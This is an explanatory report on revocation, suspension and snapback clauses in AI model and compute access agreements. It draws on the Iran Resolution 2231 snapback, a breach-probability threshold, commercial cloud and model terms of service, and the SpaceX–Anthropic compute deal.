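# Remote compute revocation and snapback clauses in AI access agreements: how they work, and their security and legal risks

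## What can be withdrawn, and who can withdraw it

An access agreement is a contract, licence or deal between governments that lets someone use an AI model, computing power or AI chips subject to conditions. The provider grants the access and may be an AI developer, a cloud company, a chip maker or a government. The counterparty receives the access and must keep the conditions. Many access agreements let the provider withdraw access after delivery. Some let the provider end it outright, while others contain a snapback clause, under which old restrictions return after a breach unless somebody acts to stop them.

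Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, rents data-centre capacity from SpaceX. Either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice after an initial period, according to company filings compared in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold two of its models from every foreign national. To comply, the company switched them off for all customers, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

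One company can hold several roles at once. Anthropic was a landlord's counterparty in the first case and a regulator's target in the second, and it is also a provider whose own customers lost the models in June. The June order also shows that the legal power to withdraw access can be separate from the technical ability to do so. The government had, or at least asserted, the legal power, but it did not run the models and could not shut off access itself, as Anthropic could. Who can withdraw something therefore depends partly on the law and partly on who physically controls it after delivery, which varies considerably with what is delivered.

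### Models, compute and capabilities

A hosted model runs on machines that the developer or a cloud company operates. Customers send it requests over the internet, often through an API (an interface that lets one program call another), and receive text or code in return. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the weights of a model served over an API, the billions of numbers that make up the model, stay on the company's servers. Because every request goes through the provider, it can end access by no longer answering. The host can also monitor use, limit the rate of requests, look for unusual activity, investigate abuse, update the safeguards or discontinue the model, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

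When a customer reaches a model through a cloud company, either that company or the model's developer can cut off access. Amazon's cloud unit, AWS, offered the models that Anthropic withdrew in June. AWS said Anthropic had asked it to cut access for "all users in all regions" (The Jakarta Post, 2026).

Once the developer publishes the weights for download, it has no technical means of withdrawing access, because users can run their copies without it. They can also retrain the model for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms, compress it to run on cheaper machines and pass the result on, possibly without the developer knowing. Websites that host the files can take them down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers a significant barrier to casual malicious users. But nobody can recall copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere, so *Toward a Threat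 Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats this kind of release as irreversible. The developer may still have a legal claim against someone who breaks the licence that came with the weights.

Compute is the processing power that developers need to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, which large data centres hold by the thousand. Customers can rent or buy the chips.

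Rented chips stay in the provider's building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) grades 20 ways of controlling AI hardware by how close each is to practical use. Suspending a cloud customer's account, or reducing the number of chips it may use, gets the top grade, "currently deployable", and cloud companies already do both routinely. But a customer who loses one provider can try another, perhaps in a country with looser rules, or can divide its work among several. The provider can sell the capacity it takes back. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that the capacity Anthropic rents "would easily be redeployed to other customers", according to Cape Fear Advisors.

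A seller's account controls do not reach chips that a customer has bought and keeps in its own building. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that chips suit regulation because they are physical objects that a supplier can withhold, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and hard to restrict. The argument is a good one before delivery, but after delivery the chips' physical form favours the buyer, who can keep them behind a locked door. Ansari observes that US export controls on chips presuppose an ability to check who is using them and for what after the sale, but do not provide it.

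Engineers have proposed ways for a seller or government to regain some control over chips. One is offline licensing, in which a chip runs at full speed only while it holds an unexpired, digitally signed licence. Ansari grades off-switches built into the hardware as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. So for now, a provider that wants to be able to cut off compute has a strong reason to rent it out rather than sell the chips.

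Compute providers also have some indirect control over models, because a large model still needs chips to run on after someone has downloaded it. If those chips belong to a cloud company, the company can refuse to run the model, even though the developer no longer has any control over the copy. The user keeps the file but has to find another machine to run it on.

A provider can also withdraw a capability and leave the rest of the model available. Fable 5 was the more widely available of the two models in the June order. When it came back, Anthropic announced that some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, would fall back to Opus 4.8, another of its models (RANE, 2026). Affected customers can still log in and get answers, but a different model produces some of them.

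Whoever controls the model can change its capabilities. A host can change a safeguard for everyone at once, while the developer of a downloadable model can publish a safer version but can't guarantee that users will install it. For the counterparty, a lost capability may be the hardest loss to notice. Anthropic announced its change, but a provider could use the same technique without telling customers, who might see only that the answers to certain questions had become worse. An agreement that promises "access" to a named model without specifying what the model must be able to do probably gives the customer little basis for a complaint.

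### Suspension, revocation and snapback

People use the terms for withdrawing access loosely. In June the US government directed Anthropic to "suspend" access, and Amazon's cloud unit described the resulting cut-off as a request to "revoke" it. The difference matters a great deal to the party that loses access, as the following hypothetical example shows.

Suppose a university rents 1,000 AI chips from a cloud company. During the first year, it could use only 100 of them at a time. The company lifted that cap after the university showed that it could keep outsiders off the system, but still requires that only staff and students use the chips. In March, the company finds from its logs that a private firm has been running jobs through a professor's account.

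The *trigger* is the event or finding that starts a withdrawal. The agreement could name either the log entry itself or a written finding by the company that an outsider had used the chips. A university would much prefer the written finding, because it would have a chance to explain the entry (perhaps the "firm" is a student's start-up) before it had any consequences.

The *cure period* is the time the counterparty has to correct a breach before it loses access. Here the university keeps its chips if it shuts the firm out and proves it has done so within 30 days.

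A *suspension* is a temporary withdrawal that leaves the agreement in force. The company might freeze only the professor's account during the 30 days and unfreeze it when the firm has gone, without anyone having to sign a new agreement.

A *revocation* lasts until the provider makes a new grant. Suppose the firm is still running jobs on day 31 and the company revokes the university's access. Removing the firm on day 40 does not restore that access. The university has to apply again, and the company can refuse or ask for a higher price.

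Under a *snapback clause*, the university would instead return to its first-year position. The cap of 100 chips comes back on day 31 unless, for instance, a joint committee of the two parties votes to keep it lifted. This is milder than revocation because the university keeps a tenth of its capacity. But it is harsher in that the cap returns by default, whereas revocation requires the company to act. A committee that deadlocks or fails to meet therefore has the same effect as one that votes against the university.

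The university in this example is at fault, but a trigger need not involve fault. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes digital certificates for high-risk AI systems and treats permission to operate as a continuing state that a regulator can end. The regulator can suspend or revoke a certificate if there is a serious incident, if evidence proves inaccurate or incomplete, if the system changes beyond what the regulator approved, or if the regulator changes its own thresholds. An operator can correct a faulty document within 30 days but may have no way to correct a new threshold, so a cure period helps little when the trigger is outside the counterparty's control. The SpaceX agreements go further, letting either side leave without a breach once the initial periods end.

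### From condition to restoration

A full withdrawal for breach passes through six steps.

1. **Condition.** The agreement sets a rule, such as the limit to staff and students.
2. **Evidence.** Somebody obtains information that bears on the rule, from usage logs, an audit, an inspection or a tip.
3. **Finding of breach.** A person or body with the authority to do so decides that the evidence shows a violation.
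4. **Legal instrument.** The provider issues the document that changes the counterparty's rights. In June this was an "is informed" letter, a private notice by which the US Commerce Department imposes a licence requirement on a named company, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) records that it went out under the signature of the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick.
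5. **Technical cut-off.** Whoever controls the machines disables the account, takes down the model or withholds the renewal of a licence.
6. **Restoration.** Access returns, in whole or in part, and perhaps on new terms. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, and customers began to regain Fable 5 on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

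Writers on international AI agreements often use broader categories. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, separates the rules, the institution that enforces them and resolves disputes, and the technical mechanisms that verify and enforce compliance. These categories work well for sorting proposals, but the third combines verification and enforcement, which are quite different jobs. A chip registry can help an inspector work out where a chip ought to be but cannot stop it from running, while an off-switch can stop the chip but may reveal nothing about whether its owner broke a rule. Someone still has to judge whether a violation occurred before enforcement begins, and good technology for verification and enforcement does not ensure that this judgement is sound.

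Real cases also skip steps. The June letter itself created the requirement for Anthropic to have a licence, so it did not rest on a finding that Anthropic had broken one. A company that ends a data-centre lease on notice needs only the legal instrument and the cut-off. With sold chips and downloaded weights, a government can make a careful finding and issue a valid order but have nobody on its side who can carry out the fifth step.

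Even when every step works, the steps may differ in scope. The June order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so Americans lost access to the models too.

### Two meanings of "automatic"

Descriptions of snapback clauses and chip licences often call them automatic. The word may describe the legal effect, the technical act or both.

In the university's case the snapback is automatic in law, so the cap returns on day 31 without anyone making a new decision. But the university will still be able to use all 1,000 chips, in breach of a second rule, until an engineer at the cloud company changes a setting.

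*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that need a current licence to operate. The licences are time-limited, so an authority could in effect revoke one by declining to renew it. When a licence expires, the chip stops or slows down without any further command, whether the authority found a breach, forgot to send the renewal or went out of business. The owner may therefore lose use of the chip while still having the legal right to use it.

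A system could combine the two. Software would read the logs, record a breach and lower the cap within seconds, before anyone could catch a mistake in the logs. In the cases known so far, a person made the decision. Lutnick signed the June letter, and within hours Anthropic removed the models and asked Amazon to do the same. On 26 June, Lutnick issued a second letter that restored access to one of the models for certain trusted partners.

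## How a snapback clause decides that a breach has occurred

The best-documented use of a snapback clause comes from nuclear diplomacy. In 2015 the UN Security Council included one in Resolution 2231, which lifted sanctions on Iran, and in 2025 three European governments used it. Anyone drafting a similar clause for chips or models must make the same seven choices: what condition triggers the clause, what evidence counts, who decides whether the condition has been met, what time limit applies, what happens if nobody acts, how many of the restrictions return, and how they are lifted again.

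### Resolution 2231, step by step

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties to the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), were China, France, Germany, Russia, the UK, the US and the European Union. The Security Council unanimously endorsed it on 20 July in Resolution 2231, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

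The condition is that participants keep their commitments under the deal. A complaint must concern "significant non-performance", a phrase the resolution does not define.

To make a complaint under paragraph 11, a participant state only has to notify the Council of an issue that it "believes" is significant non-performance. No court, panel or inspector has to agree. The Council did ask the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitor Iran's nuclear sites, to report any well-founded concern about compliance, but a complaint does not depend on such a report. The Council merely "expresses its intention" to take account of the views of the states involved and of an advisory board.

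Within 30 days of the notification, the Council must vote on a draft resolution to *keep* the sanctions lifted. If no member has submitted a draft by day 10, the Council's president must submit one. If the Council has not adopted the resolution by midnight GMT after day 30, six sanctions resolutions from 2006 to 2010 apply again.

The clause is powerful because that draft proposes keeping sanctions lifted. A Security Council resolution needs nine votes out of 15, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the UK and the US) can veto it. Russia or China could protect Iran by vetoing a resolution to restore sanctions, but vetoing this one would bring the sanctions back. A permanent member that makes a valid complaint can therefore be sure of restoring sanctions, because it can veto the draft itself.

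The 30 days also serve as a cure period. The sanctions stay off if the state that complained tells the Council that the problem is solved. Iran can't get that result just by fixing the problem or satisfying the IAEA, because that state has to agree.

Otherwise all the earlier sanctions return. The clause sets no smaller penalty for a minor breach, although the Council could vote for one. A few projects are exempt, such as the modernisation of Iran's Arak reactor. Restored sanctions also do not apply retroactively to contracts that companies signed beforehand, provided the work is consistent with the deal, Resolution 2231 and the earlier resolutions. The last condition removes much of the protection, since a contract that the earlier sanctions prohibited is hardly consistent with the resolutions that imposed them.

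Resolution 2231 has no special procedure for lifting the sanctions a second time. Once one participant has brought them back, the Council would have to pass a new resolution to lift them, and any permanent member could use its ordinary veto to block that indefinitely. The snapback also cancels the resolution's expiry date. If nobody had used the clause, the Council would have closed the Iranian nuclear file on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption.

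Iran stated in 2015 that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments, a position noted in the resolution. Using the snapback clause therefore puts at risk the limits it is meant to enforce.

### The American attempt of 2020

Only a "participant" in the deal can complain, and in 2020 the Council's members disagreed about whether the US was still one. The US had left the deal on 8 May 2018. Its Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, still notified the Council's president of a complaint on 20 August 2020, as Davenport (2020) reported in *Nations Rebuff U.S. on Iran*.

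The American ambassador, Craft, submitted the legal case the next day in *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (2020). Völkerrechtsblog's *The U.S. v. the rest of the world* identifies two arguments in it. The first was that the deal and the resolution were separate legal instruments, so leaving the deal did not affect US rights under the resolution. The second was that paragraph 10 of the resolution listed the US by name among the "JCPOA participants".

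France, Germany and the UK replied that the US had stopped being a participant when it withdrew, and that its notification was "incapable of having legal effect". *The Controversy about the Iranian Nuclear Sanctions Snapback*, published by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), quotes their statement. On 25 August the Council's president, Indonesia's ambassador Dian Triansyah Djani, said he was "not in the position to take further action", according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). DW's *UN rejects US push to 'snapback' Iran sanctions* (2020) reported that he cited a lack of consensus among the members. His successor from Niger took the same view in September, and the UN Secretary-General left the matter to the Council. Thirty days after the notification, Pompeo declared that the sanctions were back, but governments "broadly ignored" the claim, according to ASIL.

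The United States held that a participant had complained, the Council had adopted no resolution within 30 days, and the sanctions had therefore returned, as the clause provided. The opposing view was that the 30-day period had never begun. Nobody was assigned to choose between these readings, so the president's refusal to act settled the matter in practice. An AI access agreement could easily have the same gap. Its drafters need to specify who may complain, whether a party that has left or broken the agreement keeps that right, and who resolves disagreements between the parties.

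### The European activation of 2025

France, Germany and the UK (the E3) had stayed in the deal. On 28 August 2025 they notified the Council that Iran had been failing to keep its commitments since 2019, in particular by accumulating highly enriched uranium. The British representative recalled in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* that they had offered to extend Resolution 2231 if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, addressed concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations.

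Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on 9 September. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* reports that Russia considered this serious progress on the E3's conditions, and that France replied that Iran still had not been open about the location of about 450 kilograms of enriched uranium and would not agree to substantive talks with the US. A neutral body might have sided with France, but none had the authority to decide whether Iran had cured the breach.

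On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and two abstained. The draft was five votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even if no country had a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which lost by the same margin. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September.

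Iran, Russia and China raised several different objections. Iran denied any breach. China blamed the US, arguing that its withdrawal had left Iran "with no choice but to scale back its compliance". Russia called the E3 themselves "chronic violators" of the deal. Another objection, in a document that the United Nations (2025) circulated, was that a state must first refer its complaint to the deal's own dispute procedure. The E3 had invoked that procedure in January 2020, but the two sides disagreed about whether the E3 had the standing to go further.

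Better evidence could have helped resolve Iran's denial, but not most of the rest of the dispute. Paragraph 11 does not require a complaining state to have kept its own promises, and China and Russia evidently thought it should. An AI agreement would face the same argument if, for example, a government stopped supplying the chips it had promised and then complained that the buyer had dropped its safety commitments.

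More than a year later, most Council members treat the sanctions as binding, while China and Russia maintain that they expired permanently on 18 October 2025. The dispute has paralysed the committee that oversees the sanctions. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), from an independent organisation that follows the Council, reports that the committee has no chair. In April, China and Russia opposed an American request to update the sanctions list and rejected the candidates for a panel of experts that would have monitored violations.

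The dispute then spread to matters unrelated to Iran. China and Russia would not accept any allocation of committee chairs that included the Iran committee, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). As a result, by August the Council had gone a record eight months without agreed committee leaders, as Massoud (2026) reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*.

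There are signs of partial compliance. In its first six months, the committee received nine requests for exemptions from the freeze on Iranian assets, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), so at least one party took the freeze seriously enough to ask permission. The committee raised no objection to any of the requests, although China and Russia wrote each time that they did not recognise the committee.

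Only the experts could have given a fuller account, and there are none. Nichols (2026) explained in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that appointing them takes consensus. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 members supported it. France is now looking for other ways to enforce the sanctions. One possibility is a monitoring team run by like-minded countries, such as the one that replaced the UN's North Korea panel, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

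Resolution 2231 reversed the effect of the veto for one vote but left it intact for nearly every later decision. As a result, two countries could stop the UN from monitoring sanctions that three others could restore on paper. A snapback clause in an AI agreement would need to protect the monitors' appointment and budget in the same way as the snapback decision.

The snapback did not bring Iran back into compliance either. UN inspectors have been unable to verify its stockpile since Israel and the US struck its nuclear sites in June 2025. But those strikes came before the snapback, and a wider war followed in February 2026, so it is hard to say what the sanctions would have achieved without the fighting.

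### Haiti and the outside judge

The Security Council had used a different design 22 years before the Iran deal. Its Resolution 861 of 27 August 1993 suspended sanctions on Haiti after the country's president and military commander reached an agreement. The sanctions were to return if the UN Secretary-General informed the Council that the parties, or any other authorities in Haiti, had not complied in good faith. He would also tell the Council when the agreement had been fully carried out, so that it could end the sanctions.

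Here an official who was not a party to the agreement made the finding, so no government could trigger the clause just by declaring that it believed a breach had occurred. The official could also certify success, which gave Haiti's leaders a way to earn permanent relief, whereas Iran had to wait ten years, during which a complaint could end its relief.

The design has weaknesses too. "Good faith" is even vaguer than "significant non-performance". An outside judge may be slow or give in to pressure from powerful members, and the accused can withhold evidence from the judge. If the IAEA's head had been able to trigger the Iranian snapback, Iran would have had even more reason to keep inspectors out. A clause that relies on an outside judge should probably treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a breach in itself.

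The Haiti case provides little evidence of how the clause would have worked if the facts had been in doubt. The agreement had visibly broken down by October 1993, and the Security Council adopted a further resolution to bring the sanctions back.

### How likely a breach must be

Whoever makes the finding will rarely be certain of it. How certain do they need to be? Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that the counterparty broke the rule. Let *H* be the harm that a justified cut-off prevents and *D* the damage that a wrongful one does, measured in the same units. Leaving access in place has an expected cost of *pH*, because there is a probability *p* that the harm goes ahead. Cutting access off has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*. The cut-off is the better choice when *pH* is larger than (1 − *p*)*D*, which rearranges to:

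*p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*)

If wrongly cutting off access is as bad as letting a breach continue, a provider should cut access off when a breach is more likely than not. If a wrongful cut-off is nine times as bad, the provider should wait until it is 90% sure of a breach, and if letting a breach continue is nine times as bad, 10% is enough.

The formula also shows a problem with letting the accuser decide, as Resolution 2231 does. The accuser wants to prevent the harm but may suffer little of the damage from a mistake. If *D* and *H* are equal but the accuser cares about only a tenth of *D*, it will act at a probability of about 9%, when it should wait for 50%.

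People also tend to overestimate *p* when a machine raises the alarm. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 customers, and 1% of them are breaking its rules. Its monitoring software flags 95% of the customers in breach and 2% of those who comply. It will then flag 95 of the 100 customers in breach and 198 of the 9,900 who comply. Only 95 of the 293 flagged customers, or about 32%, are in breach.

Although the software is quite accurate, two in three of its alarms are false because innocent customers far outnumber those in breach. Automatically cutting off every flagged customer would therefore be worthwhile only if *H* were more than about twice *D*. For a customer such as a hospital, which might depend on the service to treat patients, *D* could well be larger than *H*.

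If a second test with the same accuracy also flags the customer, the probability of a breach rises from 32% to about 96%. This assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently, so running the same software again on the same faulty logs would not raise the probability.

The best argument for a cure period is that it gives the provider time for a second check and the customer a chance to explain. The drawback is that harm can occur in the meantime. A 30-day delay may do very little harm if an outsider has borrowed a university's account, but it may give a developer enough time to finish training a prohibited model. Once somebody has copied the finished model elsewhere, a cure period is no use.

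A provider can also choose a milder measure. Each possible response has its own *D* and *H*, and therefore its own threshold. The figures below are again invented:

| Response to an alarm | *D* | *H* | Probability of breach needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze one user's account for two days | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Cap the customer at a tenth of its chips | 10 | 15 | 40% |
| Revoke all access | 60 | 20 | 75% |

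A single alarm, at 32%, justifies the freeze but neither of the other measures. The provider could freeze the account at once, investigate during the two days and go further if the evidence gets stronger. Under Resolution 2231, by contrast, the E3 could threaten the full package of sanctions or withdraw the complaint, but needed the Council's agreement for anything in between.

The formula is hard to apply when the feared harm is a catastrophe, because nobody has good numbers for *H*. If *H* is large enough, the threshold falls so low that a provider could justify cutting off almost anyone on mere suspicion. The formula also helps only with questions of fact. In the Iranian case, even a *p* of 100% would not have resolved the arguments about who was to blame and who had the right to complain.

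### Proposed AI agreements

Some writers want international agreements that would make access to compute conditional on safety commitments. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system for stopping any attempt to train an AI model with more than an agreed amount of computation.

Al Ramiah and colleagues use a numerical limit on training computation as their condition. They mention 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs, as one possible initial ceiling. It is far easier to tell whether a developer has exceeded a number than whether it has committed "significant non-performance". They suggest that an expert panel revise the limit regularly, because developers need less computation to build an equally capable model as training methods improve. They also acknowledge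 that a developer could split one large training run into many small ones that each stay below the limit.

A central authority, either a national regulator or a treaty body, would decide whether a breach had occurred, using evidence from audits, inspections and records that the chips produce. Under the offline licensing scheme, this authority would issue the licences that chips need to keep running. It could approve or refuse a renewal based on current risk levels, the user's legal status or compliance with safety protocols. Grounds for refusal could include moving a chip to a prohibited country, a link to a disallowed user, or new export controls, which could block a renewal even if no one had committed a breach.

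Their account of offline licensing gives the authority broad power to refuse a licence but sets no standard of proof, deadline for a decision or route of appeal. It also leaves out how a treaty body would vote, and the Iranian case suggests that the voting rule matters more than almost anything else. If renewing a licence requires consensus, any member can shut down another member's chips by withholding its agreement, but if refusing one requires consensus, a state that breaks the rules can block the refusal of its own licence.

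Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that approval could be automatic under normal conditions. That would spare compliant users the risk of a deadlock. But somebody would have to decide when conditions were no longer normal, and the accused and its allies would want a veto over that decision. The drafters of Resolution 2231 dealt with this by letting one state's complaint take effect unless the others voted to stop it. A treaty body could do the same, though it would need a safeguard against complaints made in bad faith, such as a prior finding by independent inspectors.

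Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) outlines a broader bargain between states. Members would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits with other countries, and work together to stop non-members from undercutting them, in part by controlling the supply of chips. The paper isn't a draft treaty, so negotiators writing a snapback clause would still have to define a member's failure to regulate. Counting chip operations wouldn't settle this, because a government can pass a good law and then neglect to enforce it. The finding would be a judgement about a member government's conduct, like the Secretary-General's judgement of good faith in Haiti, and that government would probably contest it.

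Negotiators would also have to decide which commitments still bind a state after it loses access. Iran announced in advance that it would consider itself free of its nuclear commitments if sanctions returned. A state that accepted limits on AI in exchange for chips could do the same, and by the time of the snapback it might already have thousands of those chips in its own data centres. Cutting off new supplies would then release it from its safety commitments while leaving it with most of the computing power the agreement had provided.

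## Suspension and termination terms in model and compute contracts

In most commercial contracts for AI models and compute, the provider decides whether the customer has broken the rules and can usually cut off access before hearing the customer's side. The decision requires no vote, such as the one the Security Council held over Iran, and no finding by an outside official. The harm a wrong decision does to the customer depends on terms that many businesses accept by ticking a box when they open an account.

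### Four standard contracts

Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models. AWS rents out general cloud computing, and CoreWeave specialises in GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*; OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025; AWS's customer agreement, last updated in June (AWS, 2026); and CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022), still on its website this August. OpenAI has issued a newer version of its agreement, dated 1 January 2026. The newer version has the same liability cap, data deletion deadline and rule against refunds, according to an automated summary, ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*.

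| | Anthropic | OpenAI | AWS | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for suspension | Suspected misuse, security risk, legal bar, non-payment, higher costs, loss of a supplier | Breach, legal requirement, security emergency, non-payment | Security risk, possible liability, fraud, material breach, non-payment, insolvency | Material breach, non-payment |
| Notice of suspension | Reasonable efforts, not necessarily in advance | Reasonable efforts in advance, with exceptions | Immediate, on notice | Immediate for a material breach |
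| Partial measures | Any part of the service | May limit access; asks customer to remove an offending user first | Any part of the service, or a single user | Reserved chips or the whole account |
| Provider's exit without a breach | 30 days' notice | No general right during the term | 30 days' notice | Not addressed |
| Cure period before termination | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | None |
| Data after termination | No retrieval period in the main terms | Deleted within 30 days | Retrievable for 30 days, with exceptions | Recovery period of up to 30 days |
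| Money | Refunds not addressed in the main terms | No refunds; unpaid minimum commitment falls due | Customer pays charges incurred during suspension | Partial refund, less a recalculated charge |
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees for the service concerned | 12 months' fees |

Three of the four providers must give a customer a 30-day cure period for an ordinary breach before they terminate the contract, but they can suspend the service during that time. The university in the earlier example kept its chips while it dealt with the outside firm. Under any of these contracts, it could lose them on the first day and spend the cure period trying to get them back. None of the contracts limits how long a suspension can last, although Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to make reasonable efforts to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem.

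The provider also doesn't always need to be right about the breach. Anthropic can suspend a customer if it "reasonably believes or determines" that somebody is misusing the service, and AWS has a similar standard. OpenAI's clause applies if the customer "violates" the agreement, so on its face it provides no basis for a mistaken suspension, even if the mistake was honest. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, can suspend access under its *Master Services Agreement* if "in Licensor's sole discretion, Licensor reasonably determines" that certain risks exist. This wording is unclear, because a decision that must be reasonable isn't entirely at the company's discretion.

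A customer that proves a mistake may still recover very little. Suppose a start-up pays a model developer $200,000 a year and earns $5 million a year from a product that can't work without the model. A wrongful suspension of two months would cost it about $830,000 in sales. With a cap of 12 months' fees, it could claim at most $200,000, and probably much less, because the contracts generally exclude lost profits. Anthropic accepts no liability at all for the consequences of a suspension. (Courts may not enforce every such term.)

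Because of the cap, a provider that wrongly accuses a customer bears little of the resulting damage. It still loses the customer's fees and perhaps some reputation, which probably protects a customer that spends millions far better than one that spends a few hundred dollars a month.

Some triggers involve no fault by the customer. Anthropic may suspend access if serving the customer would cost it materially more, or if a supplier cuts off something Anthropic needs to provide the service. AWS can terminate immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", so a formal order isn't always necessary. It can also terminate if it loses a partner whose technology it uses.

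AWS normally gives former customers 30 days to retrieve their data, provided they have paid their bills. It doesn't promise this to customers whose contracts it ends under its "Termination for Cause" clause, which it can invoke because of a government request or the loss of a partner. A customer that did nothing wrong could therefore lose both its service and its contractual right to retrieve its data.

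When CoreWeave cancels a prepaid order for a material violation, it recalculates the months already used at the on-demand price and reduces the refund by the difference. Suppose a customer prepays $1.2 million for a year's use of chips, or $100,000 a month, when the on-demand price is $150,000 a month. If CoreWeave cancels after six months, the unused half of the year is worth $600,000. The first six months would have cost $900,000 on demand, $300,000 more than the customer paid for them, so the refund falls to $300,000. The wording may also allow CoreWeave to deduct the whole $900,000 without crediting the earlier payment, in which case the customer would get nothing.

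If an OpenAI customer promised to spend a minimum amount in exchange for a discount, the customer owes the unpaid part as soon as the agreement ends, unless the customer ended it because of OpenAI's breach. OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms* also let the company cancel prepaid credits without a refund if a customer tries to sell or transfer them.

### The SpaceX–Anthropic agreement

Anthropic's right to suspend its customers when a supplier fails matters more because it rents so much computing power from SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with Claude. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. The announcement did not include the price or the terms for ending the deal.

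SpaceX disclosed both two weeks later in the registration statement for its public share offering, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026, for capacity at Colossus and a second site, Colossus II. Either party could terminate on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the three-year total in its headline.

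On 28 May Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, gave a rather different account on X. He described the deal as a "180 day lease" with mutual cancellation on 90 days' notice "thereafter", and said SpaceX had asked for the short term, according to posts quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. He promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" but added that SpaceX might need the computing power back if supplies became very tight, The Next Web reported in *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

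SpaceX's final prospectus of 12 June contained a third version, in which either side could give 90 days' notice after an initial three months. Either company could then leave after about 180 days, which may be what Musk meant. Read literally, though, his posts put the notice period after the 180 days, which would make the earliest exit about nine months away. The difference is worth several billion dollars. Under the prospectus's terms, Anthropic was firmly committed to at most about $7.5 billion, a sixth of the headline figure.

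SpaceX also relied on the exit clause when answering the US securities regulator, the SEC. A company must file any contract on which its business substantially depends, even an ordinary commercial one. On 29 May, SEC staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the Anthropic agreements. Cape Fear Advisors quotes SpaceX's reply that either party could leave "without adverse contractual consequences", which SpaceX considered inconsistent with substantial dependence.

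The two companies have since expanded the deal and made it harder to leave. Anthropic's registration statement, filed on 26 October, puts its commitment at up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. The monthly payment rises to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects this month. The deal now has two agreements, and neither side can cancel one until January 2027 or the other until March 2027. After that, the 90 days' notice applies again, so the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May 2027.

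By then, separating may hurt both companies. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic, in turn, could lose the SpaceX capacity before its replacements arrive, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) point out in *Anthropic, Amended*. The chip maker AMD is due to supply the first gigawatt of a separate order in the first half of 2027, and a data centre that Anthropic is leasing from TeraWulf should follow late that year. A company can move some work to another provider in ninety days, but it can't build a data centre in that time.

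### Harm to humanity as a trigger

When the deal became public in May, Musk said in a reply on X that SpaceX also "reserves the right" to take back its computing power if Anthropic's AI did things "that harm humanity". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, noted that this condition was missing from the press release and might not be in the contract either. It is also missing from the descriptions of the terms that Willison and Cape Fear Advisors quote from the two companies' filings. The contract could still include it, because SpaceX argued that it did not have to file the agreements themselves.

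If the condition is binding, it is remarkably vague. Suppose a criminal uses Claude to break into a hospital's computers and patients die as a result. It's unclear whether Anthropic's AI or the criminal has harmed humanity, and whether a few deaths count as harm to "humanity" at all. On some readings, job losses might also qualify, as might helping an army that the person interpreting the clause dislikes.

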